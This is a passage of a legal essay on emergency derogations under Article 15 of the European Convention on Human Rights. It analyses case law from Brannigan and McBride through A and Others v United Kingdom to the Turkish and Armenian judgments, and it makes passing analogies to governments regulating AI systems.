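The government could now either involve a judge in detentions or derogate again. It chose to derogate, and the Council of Europe registered the notice on 23 December 1988. In January 1989 the police arrested Peter Brannigan and Patrick McBride under the same law. They held Brannigan for about six and a half days and McBride for just over four.

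In *Brannigan and McBride*, the applicants argued that the derogation was not a genuine response to an emergency. The violence had been going on for years, and the government had seen no need to derogate because of it from 1984 until it lost a case in 1988.

The Court rejected this strong argument by 22 votes to four. It reasoned that the government had needed the extended power since 1974 and had thought it compatible with the Convention until *Brogan*. The derogation was therefore linked to the continuing violence, even though the judgment had prompted it. On this view, a government may use Article 15 to keep a power that a court has just found unlawful, if the emergency is real and the power is strictly necessary.

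The government argued against requiring a judge to approve the longer detentions. It said that the evidence was often too sensitive to show to the detainee or his lawyer, and that a judge who extended detention on secret evidence might look like part of the police operation. The Court noted that Northern Ireland's judiciary was small and vulnerable to attack, and that public confidence in its independence mattered. It held that the decision not to involve judges was within the government's margin of appreciation.

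This was acceptable because the detainees had other protections. They could apply for *habeas corpus*, an order by which a court tests whether an arrest and detention are lawful. They had a right to see a solicitor after 48 hours, and if the police refused access before then, a court could quickly review the refusal. They could also see a doctor and have someone told of their detention. Independent reviewers reported regularly on how the law was working.

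### At least fourteen days without a judge

Three years later, Turkey relied on the same reasoning in *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996) and lost. Security forces in south-east Turkey had arrested Zeki Aksoy in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish organisation. They held him for at least fourteen days, and emergency law in the region allowed up to thirty. The Court accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency. It also found that Aksoy's captors had tortured him, which no derogation could excuse.

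On the length of the detention, the Court compared the case directly with *Brannigan and McBride*:

| | *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) | *Aksoy* (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a judge | about six and a half days, and just over four | at least fourteen days |
| Chance to have a court test the detention | *habeas corpus* | no realistic possibility |
| Lawyer | enforceable right after 48 hours | no access |
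| Family or friends | right to have them informed | no contact |
| Doctor | right to see one | no access |
| Reason for leaving out judges | risk to the standing of a small judiciary | no detailed reason |
| Strictly required? | yes | no |

Turkey answered that a public prosecutor supervised detention and that its law prohibited torture. The Court found this insufficient because Aksoy had in practice been "completely at the mercy of those holding him". It said that fourteen days was exceptionally long and had exposed him to torture as well as arbitrary detention.

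The two cases differ in almost every row of the table, so they do not show which difference was decisive. Fourteen days might have been lawful if the detainee had had a lawyer and *habeas corpus*, or it might still have been too long. The Court said it could not accept fourteen days without judicial intervention, which suggests that the length by itself counted heavily. In *Demir and Others v Turkey* (1998) it reached the same result for detentions of sixteen days or more.

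Each safeguard in the table lets someone outside the security forces find out what is happening to the detainee. A lawyer or doctor can notice abuse, and a court can order a release. The Court did not need secret intelligence about the PKK to see that Aksoy had no such contact, so the government's better knowledge of the danger did little to help its case. The Court also expected Turkey to explain why judges could not be involved, and a general reference to terrorism was not enough. A government that issued a halt order with no way to challenge it in court would probably have to give a similarly specific explanation.

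### Whether deference makes emergencies permanent

Many scholars think the Court has been too lenient, especially on whether an emergency exists at all. Greene, in *Separating Normalcy from Emergency* (2011), argues that the Court sets the threshold so low that the emergency test has become "merely a procedural hurdle". This leaves proportionality review, which courts carry out in normal times anyway, as almost the only constraint. Greene thinks this defeats the purpose of Article 15. On this view, an emergency should be clearly separate from normal times and end once the danger has passed, because only a clear boundary can protect rights in normal times.

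The Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. In *Marshall v United Kingdom* (2001), a man detained in Northern Ireland pointed out that a United Nations committee had called the emergency powers there "excessive" and had suggested that the United Kingdom end its parallel derogation under the UN Covenant. The Court still found no sign that the United Kingdom was breaching the Covenant.

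*Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wallace, 2020) compiles data on all 45 derogations up to September 2020. They had lasted 1,437 days on average, or about four years, measured from the first emergency measure to the last. The longest was the first one for Northern Ireland, at 11,025 days. Wallace concludes that States have misused Article 15 for emergencies that have become entrenched, and that the Court has allowed this.

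The average is somewhat misleading because a few very long derogations raise it. Among the 42 derogations in Wallace's table that had ended, the median length is 567 days, or about a year and a half. The five longest make up about half of all the days, and the United Kingdom and Turkey together account for about nine-tenths of the days.

The data also do not show that the Court's deference caused the long derogations. Many of the British derogations covered colonies such as Kenya and Malaya and ended in the 1950s and 1960s, before the Court set out the wide margin of appreciation in 1978. Wallace's count for Northern Ireland begins in 1954, long before the violence that the Court examined in *Ireland v United Kingdom*. A derogation may also last for decades because the violence does. Evidence of misuse would have to include how long each State kept its measures after the danger had faded,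 which cannot be determined from the durations alone.

Wallace's better evidence is what later happened to the emergency detention power. The seven-day limit that the Court accepted for Northern Ireland was temporary. In 2000 Parliament made the power of extended detention permanent across the United Kingdom, though a judicial authority now had to approve its use. The limit rose to fourteen days in 2003. In November 2005 the House of Commons rejected a government proposal for 90 days, but the limit still rose to 28 the following year and returned to fourteen only in 2012. Wallace calls this a ratchet because each new threat makes the existing power look inadequate, so governments ask for more.

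The change of 2000 also bears on *Brannigan and McBride*, in which the government had told the Court that judges could not approve extended detention without harming their independence. Seven years after the judgment, Parliament gave judges that task, and in February 2001 the government withdrew the derogation. This suggests that the obstacle was less fixed than the Court had assumed, and that closer questioning might have been useful. It does not prove that the government was wrong in 1989, since Northern Ireland had become much more peaceful by 2000.

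The main reply to the critics, given in paragraph 207, is that national authorities know the facts better than the judges in Strasbourg, who usually hear the case years later. If the Court wrongly ruled that there was no emergency, a State could be left unable to protect people. A detainee still has a safeguard if the Court wrongly accepts that there is one, because it also reviews whether the measures were strictly necessary, as it did in *Aksoy*.

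This reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. A government probably knows more than a court about how many armed men are hiding near a border. But it has no special insight into whether a detainee needs a lawyer, and it has an interest in keeping its own powers. The *Greek case* also shows that an international body can investigate a claimed emergency when it has witnesses and time. That inquiry took two years, however, and had the backing of four governments, which an individual applicant could hardly match.

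As a compromise, Wallace proposes a new protocol to the Convention. Every emergency measure would have to expire on a set date, and each State would have to set up an independent body, such as a parliamentary committee or a specialist reviewer, to examine both the threat and the response. The Strasbourg Court would then mainly check that these reviews took place and were thorough. This would suit the Court's limited access to facts, but it would depend heavily on the national reviewers' independence. The United Kingdom already had regular independent reviews in 1993, yet its second Northern Ireland derogation lasted more than twelve years.

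## 2001 to 2009: A and Others v United Kingdom and an attack that had not yet come

The United Kingdom withdrew its Northern Ireland derogation in February 2001 and had made another by December. In the earlier cases, the shooting and bombing had begun before the government derogated. This time, al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people in the United States on 11 September, and the British government feared that the United Kingdom would be attacked next.

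The dispute over the new derogation went through the British courts to the Law Lords, the senior judges in the House of Lords who then formed the country's highest court. It ended in the Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge bench that hears the Strasbourg Court's most important cases. Both courts accepted that there was an emergency but held that the government's response was unlawful.

### Detention for suspects whom the government could not deport

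Some of the people who most worried the government were foreigners it wanted to deport but could not. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) the Strasbourg Court had held that Article 3 forbids a State to send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, however dangerous the person is. British law allowed the authorities to detain someone for deportation only for as long as the deportation reasonably took. If no safe country would accept a suspect, the authorities had to prosecute or release him, and the government said the rules of evidence and the high standard of proof could make prosecution impossible.

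Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the Home Secretary to certify a foreign national as a suspected international terrorist. The Home Secretary had to reasonably believe that the person's presence was a risk to national security and reasonably suspect that the person was a terrorist. The definition of a terrorist included anyone who supported or assisted an international terrorist group. The authorities could then detain the person indefinitely without charge, even though deportation was impossible. A detainee could go free at any time by agreeing to leave the country.

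The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) records how quickly the United Kingdom acted. The Home Secretary made the derogation order on 11 November 2001, and the government introduced the Bill the next day. Parliament passed the 125-clause Bill in two weeks, with three days of debate in the House of Commons. The government lodged its notice of derogation in Strasbourg on 18 December, and the next day the authorities detained six of the eleven men who later brought the case.

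The United Kingdom detained sixteen people under Part 4, including the eleven applicants. The applicants went first to Belmarsh Prison in London, which gave the case its usual name. One left for Morocco after three days and another for France after just under three months. Three of the others spent about three years and three months in detention.

The detainees had more safeguards than Aksoy had in Turkey, and in some ways more than Brannigan and McBride. They could see lawyers and appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal of independent judges. SIAC also had to review each certificate regularly. Part 4 would expire after five years, and Parliament had to renew it annually after the first fifteen months.

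This protection had serious gaps. SIAC could rely on secret evidence that neither the detainee nor his lawyer could see, although a security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, argued on his behalf. The government's burden was also light. SIAC held that reasonable suspicion fell "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities", and it cancelled one of the sixteen certificates. The derogation eventually failed, but for a reason that had little to do with these procedures.

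### The Law Lords accept an emergency

The first seven applicants challenged the derogation before SIAC, which ruled in July 2002. It held that the public evidence was enough to show an emergency and that the secret evidence confirmed it. It also held that detention could be strictly necessary even if other methods might have protected the public. But it quashed the derogation order because the Act covered only foreigners, while the evidence showed "beyond argument" that the threat did not come only from them.

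The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October. It considered that British and foreign suspects were not in comparable positions, because British suspects had a right to live in the country, while foreign suspects had only a right not to be removed for the time being.

Nine Law Lords heard the final appeal instead of the usual five. *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a set of comments in the Modern Law Review, calls the size of the panel unprecedented. On 16 December 2004 the Law Lords upheld SIAC's finding of an emergency by eight votes to one.

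The Attorney General had argued that an emergency could be imminent if a group that had shown the will and capacity to commit an atrocity credibly threatened one that might come without warning. He added that this was above all for ministers to judge. *The Role of Derogations from the ECHR* (Fenwick and Fenwick, 2019) reports that the Law Lords largely accepted this second point. It cites a passage in which Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, said that whether an emergency exists is primarily a question for the government, which has the expertise to assess intelligence and threat levels, and that the courts should review its answer with restraint.

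The Law Lords also had the findings of SIAC, which had examined the secret evidence. They asked only whether there was reason to overturn SIAC's conclusion. Lord Bingham and Lord Scott let it stand with considerable hesitation.

Lord Bingham's reasons are persuasive on the forecast. Predicting whether al-Qaeda would attack Britain meant weighing intelligence sources and guessing what particular people would do, and judges have no special skill at either. His reasons are weaker on the meaning of "the life of the nation", which is a question of treaty interpretation that an intelligence service knows no more about than a court does.

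Lord Hope considered how an emergency could exist when no attack was known to be coming. The Home Secretary had told Parliament in October 2001 that no immediate intelligence pointed to a specific threat to the United Kingdom, and the government said much the same the following March. Lord Hope concluded that there was already an emergency, "constituted by the threat that these attacks will be carried out", but of a different kind or level from the one that would follow if they were. He thought the country had not reached the stage of imminent attack, but accepted that nobody might be able to tell when it had, because attacks were likely to come without warning.

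This distinction could have limited what the government was allowed to do. If an emergency has levels, a measure that would be strictly necessary just before an attack might be excessive while the attack is only a possibility.

### Lord Hoffmann's dissent

Lord Hoffmann agreed that there was credible evidence of a threat of serious terrorist attack, but he did not think such an attack would threaten the life of the nation. Public Law for Everyone's *Belmarsh and the UK constitution #2* (2013) quotes his central sentence, that terrorist violence, though serious, put neither the country's institutions nor its "existence as a civil community" in danger. He concluded that the nation's life was at risk "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

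On this view, the danger, however many people it might kill, has to be one that could bring down the State or break up the society it governs. Since al-Qaeda could do neither, the derogation was invalid, and there was no need to ask whether detention was strictly necessary.

The dissent fits the treaty's wording well. Article 15 refers to the life of the nation, not the lives of its people, and the definition in *Lawless* refers to the organised life of the community. The dissent also gives the emergency test some force of its own, which many critics of the Strasbourg Court have wanted.

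Lord Hoffmann's test is much harder to reconcile with the Court's decision in *Lawless*. Irish institutions were working more or less normally in July 1957, and the IRA was nowhere near overthrowing them, so Ireland would probably have lost under his test. The test also seems to prevent a State from relying on Article 15 in some terrible situations, such as an expected attack that would kill many thousands of people but leave Parliament and the courts standing. He could have replied that the ordinary law already gives a State a good deal of room to prevent mass murder, and that only detention without trial was at issue.

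Public Law for Everyone traces the disagreement between Lord Hoffmann and the majority to their views on how easily fundamental rights should give way to other interests. That may be right, but the majority also had the more ordinary reason that the Strasbourg Court had never set the threshold as high as Lord Hoffmann did.

### The suspects whom the Act left free

The Attorney General argued that ministers and Parliament should judge the response to the threat, as well as the threat itself. Seven of the eight judges who had accepted that there was an emergency disagreed, and Lord Walker dissented. Lord Bingham wrote that the Attorney General was "wrong to stigmatise judicial decision-making as in some way undemocratic". Parliament itself had passed the Human Rights Act 1998, which required British courts to review whether public authorities complied with the Convention and gave a right of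 appeal on derogations.

The majority then compared the foreign suspects with British ones. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. SIAC had found that the threat came from British nationals as well as foreigners, and nobody had challenged that finding. Intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years.
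2. The British part of the threat might be smaller, but the government did not say that it was different in kind.
3. Part 4 gave no power to detain British suspects.
4. The authorities presumably did not ignore those suspects, so they must have had some other way of dealing with them.
5. If that other way was good enough, it would have been good enough for foreigners too, and detaining them was not strictly required.
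6. If it was not good enough, the Act left a danger of the same kind at large, and was not rationally aimed at the emergency.

According to Public Law for Everyone, Lady Hale inferred that the authorities had found a milder way to deal with the British suspects. This weakened the case for the derogation, because it was difficult to explain why they had to detain equally dangerous foreign nationals.

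This argument appeals to courts partly because they can assess it without secret intelligence. The judges took the government's account of the danger as given and compared it with what the government had done, so they did not have to estimate how likely an attack was or how dangerous any particular detainee might be.

The weak point is the last step. A measure that deals with only part of a danger can still reduce it, and governments often have good reasons for starting with one part. If the police can watch only a hundred of two hundred suspects, detaining half lets them watch the rest. The British government made this argument when the case reached Strasbourg. To answer it, a court needs some view on whether the people affected were the right ones to start with.

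There was also some direct evidence that a milder measure could work. In April 2004 SIAC had released the fifth applicant on bail. He had to stay at home with an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day, keep no computer or mobile phone, and see almost nobody outside his family. The detainees argued that strict conditions like these would stop a suspect from taking part in terrorism, and Lord Bingham found it "hard to see why this would not be so". But this one case does not show that such conditions would have worked for everyone. SIAC had called the release exceptional and granted it because detention had made the man seriously ill, and it was satisfied that the conditions minimised the risk from him.

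The detainees' freedom to leave the country was the next problem. SIAC had counted it in the government's favour because it showed the Act went no further than protecting the United Kingdom. Lord Bingham thought it made sense for immigration control, which aims to remove people from the country, but not for stopping an attack. A man who could plan a bombing from London could presumably plan one from France, and it was difficult to believe the government thought the detainees so dangerous if it was willing to let them go there.

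The majority also found the Act too broad. The notice of derogation concerned the emergency that followed 11 September, but Part 4 could in principle cover supporters of groups that had no link to al-Qaeda. SIAC had tried to solve this in 2003 by requiring such a link in every case, which protected the individuals before it but did not change the text of the Act.

Finally, the majority held that Part 4 breached Article 14 of the Convention, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. The United Kingdom had derogated from the right to liberty but not from Article 14. Foreign and British suspects were in the same position for this purpose, because the State considered both dangerous and could deport neither.

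The government had been warned about most of this. A committee of senior politicians under Lord Newton reviewed the Act and reported in December 2003 that nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities for suspected involvement in international terrorism were British. It called for a new law that would apply to everyone and need no derogation. In a February 2004 report quoted by Human Rights Watch, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still doubted that such wide powers were strictly required.

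The government replied to Lord Newton that it would be hard to defend using "such draconian powers" against British citizens. The Joint Committee found this reply extraordinary, because foreigners have the same interest in liberty as citizens.

The Law Lords quashed the derogation order, but under the Human Rights Act they could only declare Part 4 incompatible with the Convention, so Part 4 stayed in force and the remaining detainees were held until March 2005. Parliament then replaced Part 4 with control orders, which placed restrictions such as curfews on terrorist suspects of any nationality. The government withdrew the derogation on 16 March.

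### A government disputes the ruling of its own highest court

The eleven men had already complained to Strasbourg in January 2005, while most of them were still in detention and had no right to compensation. At first the government said it would not rely on the derogation. In February 2008 it changed its mind and asked the Grand Chamber to find that the Law Lords had been wrong.

The applicants objected that a government should not be able to use the European Court of Human Rights to appeal against its own supreme court. The Court agreed that the situation was unusual but found no rule against it. The applicants had asked the Court to decide whether their detention was lawful, so the government could raise every defence it had.

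As in *Lawless*, the Court began with the ordinary article. Article 5(1)(f) allows a State to detain someone "against whom action is being taken with a view to deportation". The government said it had kept the possibility of deporting the men under active review, but the Court did not think this amounted to action. The government had not started talks with Algeria or Jordan about assurances of safe treatment until the end of 2003, and one applicant was stateless and had nowhere to go. The defence succeeded only for the two men who had left early on, because the authorities were then still finding out where they could send them.

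The government also asked the Court, in applying Article 5 itself, to weigh each man's liberty against the danger to the public. The Court refused because Article 5 contains a closed list of grounds for detention, and a State cannot add to it by appealing to a balance of interests. The government would therefore lose unless its derogation was valid.

The applicants also complained under Article 3, from which states cannot derogate. Eight psychiatrists had reported that indefinite detention was causing or seriously worsening the men's mental illnesses, though a psychiatrist instructed by the government disputed both their methods and their conclusions. The Court accepted that the uncertainty must have caused great distress. It found no breach because the men could challenge both the Act and their own certificates, and so had some prospect of release.

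On the derogation, the Court repeated in paragraph 173 that states have a wide margin of appreciation, as it had held in *Ireland v United Kingdom*. In paragraph 174 it added that national courts are among the "national authorities" given this margin. Because the Law Lords had examined both the emergency and the response, the Court would depart from their conclusions only if they had misread Article 15 or the Court's case law on it, or had reached a "manifestly unreasonable" result.

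This helped the government on the emergency test, which it had won in the domestic courts, but hurt it on strict necessity, which it had lost there. The margin of appreciation, which had protected ministers in the Northern Ireland cases, now mostly protected a domestic ruling against them.

### Whether the fear of an attack was enough

The applicants argued that no court had accepted an "inchoate fear of a terrorist attack" as an emergency when nobody had declared the attack imminent. They said that in all the earlier examples the terrorism was already under way and clearly threatened the whole infrastructure of Northern Ireland or south-east Turkey. They also relied on the *Greek case*, in which the Commission had required an emergency to be actual or imminent.

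They had support from outside the case. In August 2002 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had written that "general appeals to an increased risk of terrorist activity" could not by themselves justify a derogation, and that the United Kingdom would have to show detailed information pointing to a real and imminent danger. Under the Siracusa Principles, which experts drew up in 1984 on the parallel clause of the UN Covenant, a State may not impose emergency measures "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

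The Court answered in paragraph 177 that the authorities could reasonably fear an imminent attack when the government derogated. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked the United Kingdom, but terrorists might commit an atrocity "without warning at any time". It held that a danger can count as imminent without the State having to "wait for disaster to strike", because Article 15 is meant to let States protect people from future risks.

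The Court's reasoning is close to that of the Attorney General, who, as Fenwick and Fenwick report, had told the Law Lords that the government "need not wait for disaster to strike". The Court also went further than Lord Hope, who had found an emergency while accepting that the stage of imminent attack had not arrived. "Imminent" ordinarily means that something will happen soon, but the Court applied the word to an event that could happen at any time, even if it might not happen for years.

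This makes good practical sense because terrorists try to give no warning, and a State that had to wait for signs of a particular attack might never be able to act in time. The same is true of other sudden dangers that officials suspect but cannot date, possibly including one from an AI system. But a great many dangers could arise "at any time", and a State could call almost any of them imminent if suddenness were enough.

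The evidence in the case suggests some limits. Al-Qaeda had just carried out an attack of the kind the government feared. According to Lord Hope's summary, a significant number of foreign nationals in Britain had the will and the capability to mount equally destructive attacks, and there was growing evidence of preparations to use weapons of mass destruction. Every national judge, including Lord Hoffmann, had found the danger credible. The fear was therefore more definite than the word "inchoate" implies. However, the Court did not say how likely an attack had to be, or whether any one of these facts was essential.

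The Court named no earlier case in which a threat alone had been enough. *Lawless* comes closest, since the judges accepted a forecast of what might happen on 12 July, but that forecast followed seven months of attacks. Paragraph 177 therefore extended the law, although the Court presented it as an interpretation of an existing requirement.

In the same paragraph, the Court said that judges must assess the threat mainly on the facts known when the State derogated, but may also consider what came to light later. It cited the bombings and attempted bombings in London in July 2005 as tragic proof that the danger had been very real.

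Those attacks came four months after the government had withdrawn the derogation, and Fenwick and Fenwick list them among the attacks that British nationals carried out. The government could not have used Part 4 against British nationals. The bombings were therefore evidence for the emergency but also evidence against the measure, though the Court drew only the first conclusion.

It is less clear how a court would treat the absence of an attack. The rule allows later information to count against a government as well as for it. But if no attack came, that might mean that the danger never existed, that the police had prevented an attack, or that the terrorists were still waiting. A court could rarely tell which, so in practice later events will probably help governments more often than they hurt them.

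### How long an emergency may last and what it must threaten

The applicants next argued that an emergency must be temporary, as the United Nations Human Rights Committee had said of measures that derogate from the UN Covenant. In paragraph 178 the Court replied that its case law had never expressly required this, and that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. The length of an emergency could still affect whether the response was proportionate. The Court did not consider the British measures invalid for lack of a time limit, because they dated from the immediate aftermath of 11 September and Parliament reviewed them every year.

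Greene, who thinks an emergency has to end, argues that in this paragraph the Court "abolished the very concept that justifies a state of emergency". The criticism is especially strong here because it was hard to say what would count as the end of the threat from al-Qaeda. The group had no single command whose surrender would end the threat, and Greene notes that even the killing of its leader in 2011 seemed unlikely to end the campaign against it.

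A court would struggle to apply a strict time limit, however. A judge can ask whether a threat still exists, but if it does, the judge can hardly declare the emergency over because it has lasted too long. Treating duration as a matter of proportionality at least allows a court to find that a measure acceptable in the first months is no longer acceptable in the fifth year. The weakness is that this depends on courts asking whether a measure has gone on too long, and in this case the Strasbourg Court did not need to.

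The Court then turned to Lord Hoffmann's dissent, on which the applicants had mainly relied. In paragraph 179 it said that it had previously considered "a much broader range of factors" in deciding how serious a threat to the nation was. It had found emergencies even when the State's institutions did not seem to be in as much danger as Lord Hoffmann required.

The Court did not list the factors, but its earlier judgments suggest that they include loss of life, danger to a State's territory, damage to regional institutions and, in *Lawless*, harm to relations with a neighbouring country. SIAC had gone much further in 2003, when it held that the nation's life included its diplomatic, cultural and tourism-related activities abroad. The Strasbourg Court did not adopt that view, and had no need to consider it, because the government had produced evidence of attacks planned against the United Kingdom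 itself.

Paragraph 179 is a rather thin answer to Lord Hoffmann. He had made an argument about what the words of Article 15 mean, and the Court replied, correctly, that it had not read them that way in earlier cases.

The applicants also pointed out that no other member State had derogated because of al-Qaeda, although others were under threat too. The Court called this "striking" but accepted that each government had to make its own assessment of the danger to its people. It gave weight to the views of ministers and Parliament, and significant weight to those of the national courts. It agreed with the majority of the Law Lords that there was an emergency.

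### Why the detention still failed

On strict necessity, the government put forward five reasons why the Law Lords had been wrong, and the Court rejected them all:

| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The Law Lords should have left more latitude to ministers and Parliament | The margin of appreciation concerns the Court's relations with States, and does not apply in the same way between a country's own courts and its government |
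| They judged the Act in the abstract, not each man's case | A court weighs the measure against the general threat, and if it fails there, the individual cases need no separate examination |
| States may treat foreigners differently in immigration matters | Part 4 was a security measure, and the threat came from both groups |
| Detaining British Muslims might have helped extremists to recruit | There was no evidence that British Muslims would react significantly worse to this than to the detention of foreign Muslims |
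| It made sense to deal with the most serious source of danger first | The national courts, including SIAC, which had seen the secret evidence, were not convinced that foreigners were the more serious threat |

The first answer has the widest consequences. The Court described the margin of appreciation as "a tool to define relations between the domestic authorities and the Court". The margin exists partly because judges in Strasbourg are further from the events than judges in London. A national court may therefore review an emergency measure more strictly than Strasbourg would, and Strasbourg will normally support a careful review.

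The second answer can help people even when the evidence against them individually looks strong. Some of the applicants may well have been dangerous. SIAC said it had no doubt that the eleventh was a senior and active member of a group linked to al-Qaeda. He still won, because the Act that authorised his detention was unlawful in its general design.

The Court's last answer deals with the weak point in the Law Lords' reasoning. The Court rejected the government's argument because the government had not shown that the people it detained were the most serious part of the danger. It did not say that a State must tackle every part of a danger at once. A State that could prove it had targeted the most serious part might be able to defend a partial measure, although it would need evidence that had persuaded its own courts.

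The Court stated its conclusion more narrowly than the Law Lords had. In paragraph 190 it found the measures disproportionate "in that they discriminated unjustifiably between nationals and non-nationals". The applicants had listed milder alternatives, including control orders, new criminal offences and the use of intercepted communications as evidence at trial, but the Court did not decide whether any would have been enough. It found a breach of the right to liberty for nine of the eleven men.

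If the fault lay in the unequal treatment, a government might try to cure it by detaining British suspects as well, which would make the Act fairer but considerably harsher. The Law Lords' comments on tags and house arrest suggest that such a law could still fail for other reasons. Neither court had to rule on the question, because Parliament had chosen control orders instead.

Fenwick and Fenwick think that the two judgments may have made other governments wary of derogating, because they showed that a State could lose even when a court accepted that there was an emergency. They also think the Strasbourg Court would probably have upheld further derogations from the right to liberty in response to the terrorist attacks of the mid-2010s, depending on the exact measures. After *A and Others*, a State facing a serious terrorist threat could expect to pass the emergency test without much difficulty,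 but it still had to show that its measures were proportionate.

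## 2018 to 2024: judgments on Türkiye, Armenia and France

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. The government declared a state of emergency, gave notice of a derogation, and detained or dismissed judges, civil servants, journalists and many others. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v Turkey* (2018) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the attempted coup had created an emergency under Article 15. The Court has repeated this finding in at least five later cases, according to its 2025 guide. A coup directly threatens the institutions of government, so this emergency would probably have met even Lord Hoffmann's test.

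The disputes were therefore mostly about what Türkiye did during the emergency, and the Court often ruled against it.

### Measures with no real link to the emergency

A measure taken during an emergency is not necessarily part of the response to it. Vedat Şorli shared two Facebook posts containing a caricature and a photograph of the Turkish President, with satirical comments. The authorities detained him, and a court sentenced him to eleven months and twenty days in prison for insulting the President but suspended the judgment for five years, according to the European Court of Human Rights' case summary, *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021). The European Court found a breach of freedom of expression despite Türkiye's derogation. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports that the government had offered no evidence that the state of emergency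 made the prosecution necessary.

The Court took a similar approach to detention under ordinary law. In *Kavala v Turkey* (2019) and *Sabuncu and Others v Turkey* (2020), the authorities had detained people before trial under a provision that required factual evidence of a strong suspicion and that had not changed during the emergency. The Court found no such evidence. It also found that Article 15 could not justify the detention, because Türkiye had not applied any derogating measure. A State that wants to rely on a derogation therefore has to create an exception to its ordinary rules in law, rather than apply those rules loosely.

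A measure based on an emergency decree can still lack the necessary link to the emergency. In *Ahmet Hüsrev Altan v Turkey* (2021), prosecutors had used such a decree to restrict access to an investigation file. They issued the restriction as a general order before the applicant's arrest and lifted it after filing the indictment, while the emergency was still in force. The Court concluded that the restriction was not an appropriate response to the emergency.

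This is a little hard to reconcile with *Ireland v United Kingdom*, where the Court declined to hold a later softening of the rules against the government. The difference may be that Britain added safeguards as conditions allowed, whereas the Turkish restriction ended at an ordinary stage of a criminal case. That timing suggests the restriction had more to do with the prosecution than with the attempted coup.

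### Fading danger and urgent action

The rule that the necessity test becomes stricter as an emergency loses intensity comes from *Baş v Turkey* (2020), which concerned a detained judge. The European Court of Human Rights still allowed for gradual improvements, as in *Ireland v United Kingdom*. But according to the Court's guide, where a measure interferes with a fundamental right, the Court will examine whether public safety still strictly requires that measure.

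A court that followed *Baş* in a case like *Lawless* would have to consider the danger in the autumn as well as in July. However, the rule sets no timetable and gives no way to measure the danger's intensity. It is easier to apply to a coup, where the authorities can see whether they have regained control, than to a danger whose size nobody knows. For that kind of danger, what officials have learned since they acted may matter more than how much time has passed.

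*Pişkin v Turkey* (2020) concerned a public employee dismissed under an emergency decree. The Court was prepared to accept a simplified procedure for immediately dismissing officials who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. It still found a breach of the right to a fair trial, because the Turkish courts' judgments did not show that they had examined the employee's arguments in any depth. The decree had not limited the courts' powers of review, and the derogation could not excuse what was in effect a refusal to use them.

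The Court also held that if an emergency decree does not clearly exclude judicial review, national courts must read it as allowing enough review to prevent arbitrary decisions. It did not approve decrees that do exclude review. It added that a State would be acting inconsistently with the rule of law if it removed a whole range of civil claims from the courts without restraint, even in an emergency.

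The ruling treats the speed of a decision and the quality of the later review as separate questions. By analogy, a minister could perhaps order a company to shut down an AI system without a hearing, as long as a court could later examine the evidence and the company's objections rather than merely repeat the minister's reasons.

### An opposition newspaper in Yerevan

Mehmet Hasan Altan, whose case established that the attempted coup was an emergency, was a journalist and academic. The Court found that his detention had breached his rights to liberty and freedom of expression. It held that an emergency "must not serve as a pretext for limiting freedom of political debate", and that emergency measures should aim to protect the democratic order. The rule also has a practical reason, which is that if a government can silence its critics during an emergency, it becomes harder to question whether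 the emergency is real.

Three years later, in *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied the rule to a company, the publisher of the opposition daily *Haykakan Zhamanak*. After a disputed presidential election in February 2008, opposition supporters held daily rallies in the capital, Yerevan, that at times drew tens of thousands of people. Early on 1 March the police cleared their camp by force. Crowds gathered again nearby, and clashes in the surrounding streets worsened through the day. Protesters burned vehicles, some threw petrol bombs, and people looted shops. Ten people died, eight of them civilians.

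At about 10.30 that night the President declared a state of emergency in Yerevan for twenty days. Among other restrictions, the decree limited media reports on national affairs to official information. The disorder ended within hours, but on the night of 3 March national security officers at the printing works read the next edition of *Haykakan Zhamanak* and stopped the printing without giving a reason. On 13 March the President replaced the restriction with a ban on "obviously false or destabilising information" and on calls to join illegal activities. The company tried to print the newspaper again that night, and the officers stopped it again. The newspaper did not reappear until 21 March, after the emergency had ended.

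Armenia argued that there had been an emergency as defined in *Lawless*, and that it had a wide margin of appreciation in judging the danger. A parliamentary inquiry had also concluded that the state of emergency was necessary. The company did not explicitly dispute that there had been an emergency. The Court examined the question anyway, and did so before considering freedom of expression, the reverse of its usual order.

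It accepted that the views of the government and Parliament carried weight, but noted that no Armenian court had ever examined the need for the emergency. It then went through the evidence:

- The violence had followed ten days of peaceful protest, and the police had used excessive force to clear the camp.
- There was no evidence that anyone had planned to hand out weapons there to start a riot, or that the demonstrators had attacked first.
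- The main crowd of several thousand had stayed peaceful, while small groups committed the violence in nearby streets.
- Nothing showed that these groups had firearms, or that protesters had caused any of the deaths.

The Court called what happened a "serious public-order situation" but unanimously held that the government had failed to show with evidence that the events threatened the life of the nation. The derogation was therefore invalid, and the Court did not need to consider whether the measures were strictly necessary.

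The Court reached this result even though the violence in Yerevan that day killed more people than the attacks it described in *Lawless*. In *Lawless* it asked only whether Ireland had "reasonably deduced" an emergency, but it required Armenia to prove its claim convincingly. It repeated its usual wording about a wide margin of appreciation, so it did not openly change the standard.

One likely explanation is that the judges did not depend on the government for the facts. The Court had already examined the same day's events in two cases, from 2018 and 2020, and Armenia produced nothing to cast doubt on those findings. The usual argument for deference was therefore much weaker. The demonstrators were also exercising a Convention right, the freedom of assembly.

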